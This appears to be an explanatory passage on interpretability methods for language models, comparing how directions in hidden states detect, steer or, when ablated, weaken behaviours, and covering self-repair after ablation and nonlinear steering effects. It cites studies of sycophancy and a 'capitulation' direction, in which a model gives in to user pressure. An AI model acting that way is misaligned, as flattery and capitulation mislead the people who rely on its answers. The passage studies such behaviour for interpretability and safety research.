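Detection, steering and ablation test different properties of a direction. A direction detects a behaviour if scores along it predict the behaviour, and it steers the behaviour if adding it to the hidden states changes the behaviour. In ablation, researchers remove each hidden state's component along the direction and check whether the behaviour weakens. A large push along a direction can change what a model does even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction, so ablating a direction that steers a behaviour may not weaken that behaviour.

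In a 2026 check on a Llama 3 model, a difference-of-means direction and a logistic regression direction both detected sycophancy with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data. Steering along either direction changed how often the model was sycophantic. Ablating the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy, but ablating the logistic direction had no clear effect. This may be because removing the best direction for detection can leave much of the difference between the class means in place, as in the two-dimensional example. However, the difference of means isn't always the better choice. If sycophantic answers are also longer, it will point partly towards length.

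*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses ablation to study a similar behaviour, in which a model gives in to the user, across eight models from two families. Ablation can change a model's first answer as well as its response to pressure, so the comparison includes only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without ablation. As a control, the study also ablates a direction that had failed an earlier validation test. If ablating this direction also changed the behaviour, ablation would probably be disturbing the model generally. The study concludes that the capitulation direction has a causal role where it was strongly validated.

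Class separation may help predict which directions steer well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering worked better for datasets whose positive and negative examples were further apart in the hidden states, and for datasets where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. This comparison is between datasets, so it doesn't show that increasing the separation would improve steering.

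### Compensation after an ablation

An ablation that doesn't change behaviour is weaker evidence than one that does, because other parts of the network can compensate for what is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer, which moves information between token positions, was disabled in a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several model families when they disabled single attention heads, the parallel units within such a layer. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. In some cases later components overcorrected, so the effect ended up larger than before.

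Some of the compensation comes from normalisation, which language models apply repeatedly to bring their hidden states to a standard size. Removing one component can make a hidden state smaller, and normalisation then enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the compensation to small sets of neurons.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that these neurons oppose a component all the time and that ablation merely ends the opposition, so the word "compensation" may be misleading. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the correct word and a later neuron subtracts a third of whatever the component adds. Together they add 2. Deleting the component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2, which understates the component's own contribution of 3.

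Removing several components together can reveal backups that a single ablation misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main group of components behind a behaviour, then looks for others that matter only after that removal. These studies mostly removed components such as attention heads. Erasing a direction from every layer leaves the model fewer ways to compensate, but later layers could still rebuild the information from nonlinear traces or express it along another direction. If ablating the direction of a harmfulness probe left refusals unchanged, the model might not use that direction, or it might have another way to produce the same answer.

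### One vector that steers four tasks

Adding more of a direction to a model's hidden states can produce a different behaviour, although steering experiments usually assume that it produces more of the same one. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested this assumption by training a single vector v to steer a language model towards four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Which task the model did depended only on the strength α at which he added αv to the hidden states. At each of four strengths, the model did one of the tasks and not the others.

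In a second experiment, he trained two vectors, each of which steered the model towards a different task. Adding both at once made the model perform a third, unrelated task instead of either one or a mixture of the two. So the effects of two directions don't necessarily add up, even when each works as intended alone.

A linear probe could not represent the first result. For a probe with weights w, adding αv changes the score by α(w·v). As α grows, the score therefore moves steadily in one direction, while the model's behaviour switches from task to task. Equal changes in the score need not correspond to equal changes in behaviour, or even to the same kind of behaviour.

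One could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because he trained them to have unusual effects, whereas a difference of means comes from the hidden states of real inputs. He replies that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are strange too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better. He invites critics to define "natural" precisely enough to exclude his examples. The experiments prove only that such vectors exist, and he accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Researchers have to test a particular harmfulness or sycophancy direction at several strengths to find out whether it does, because success at one strength is weak evidence about the others.
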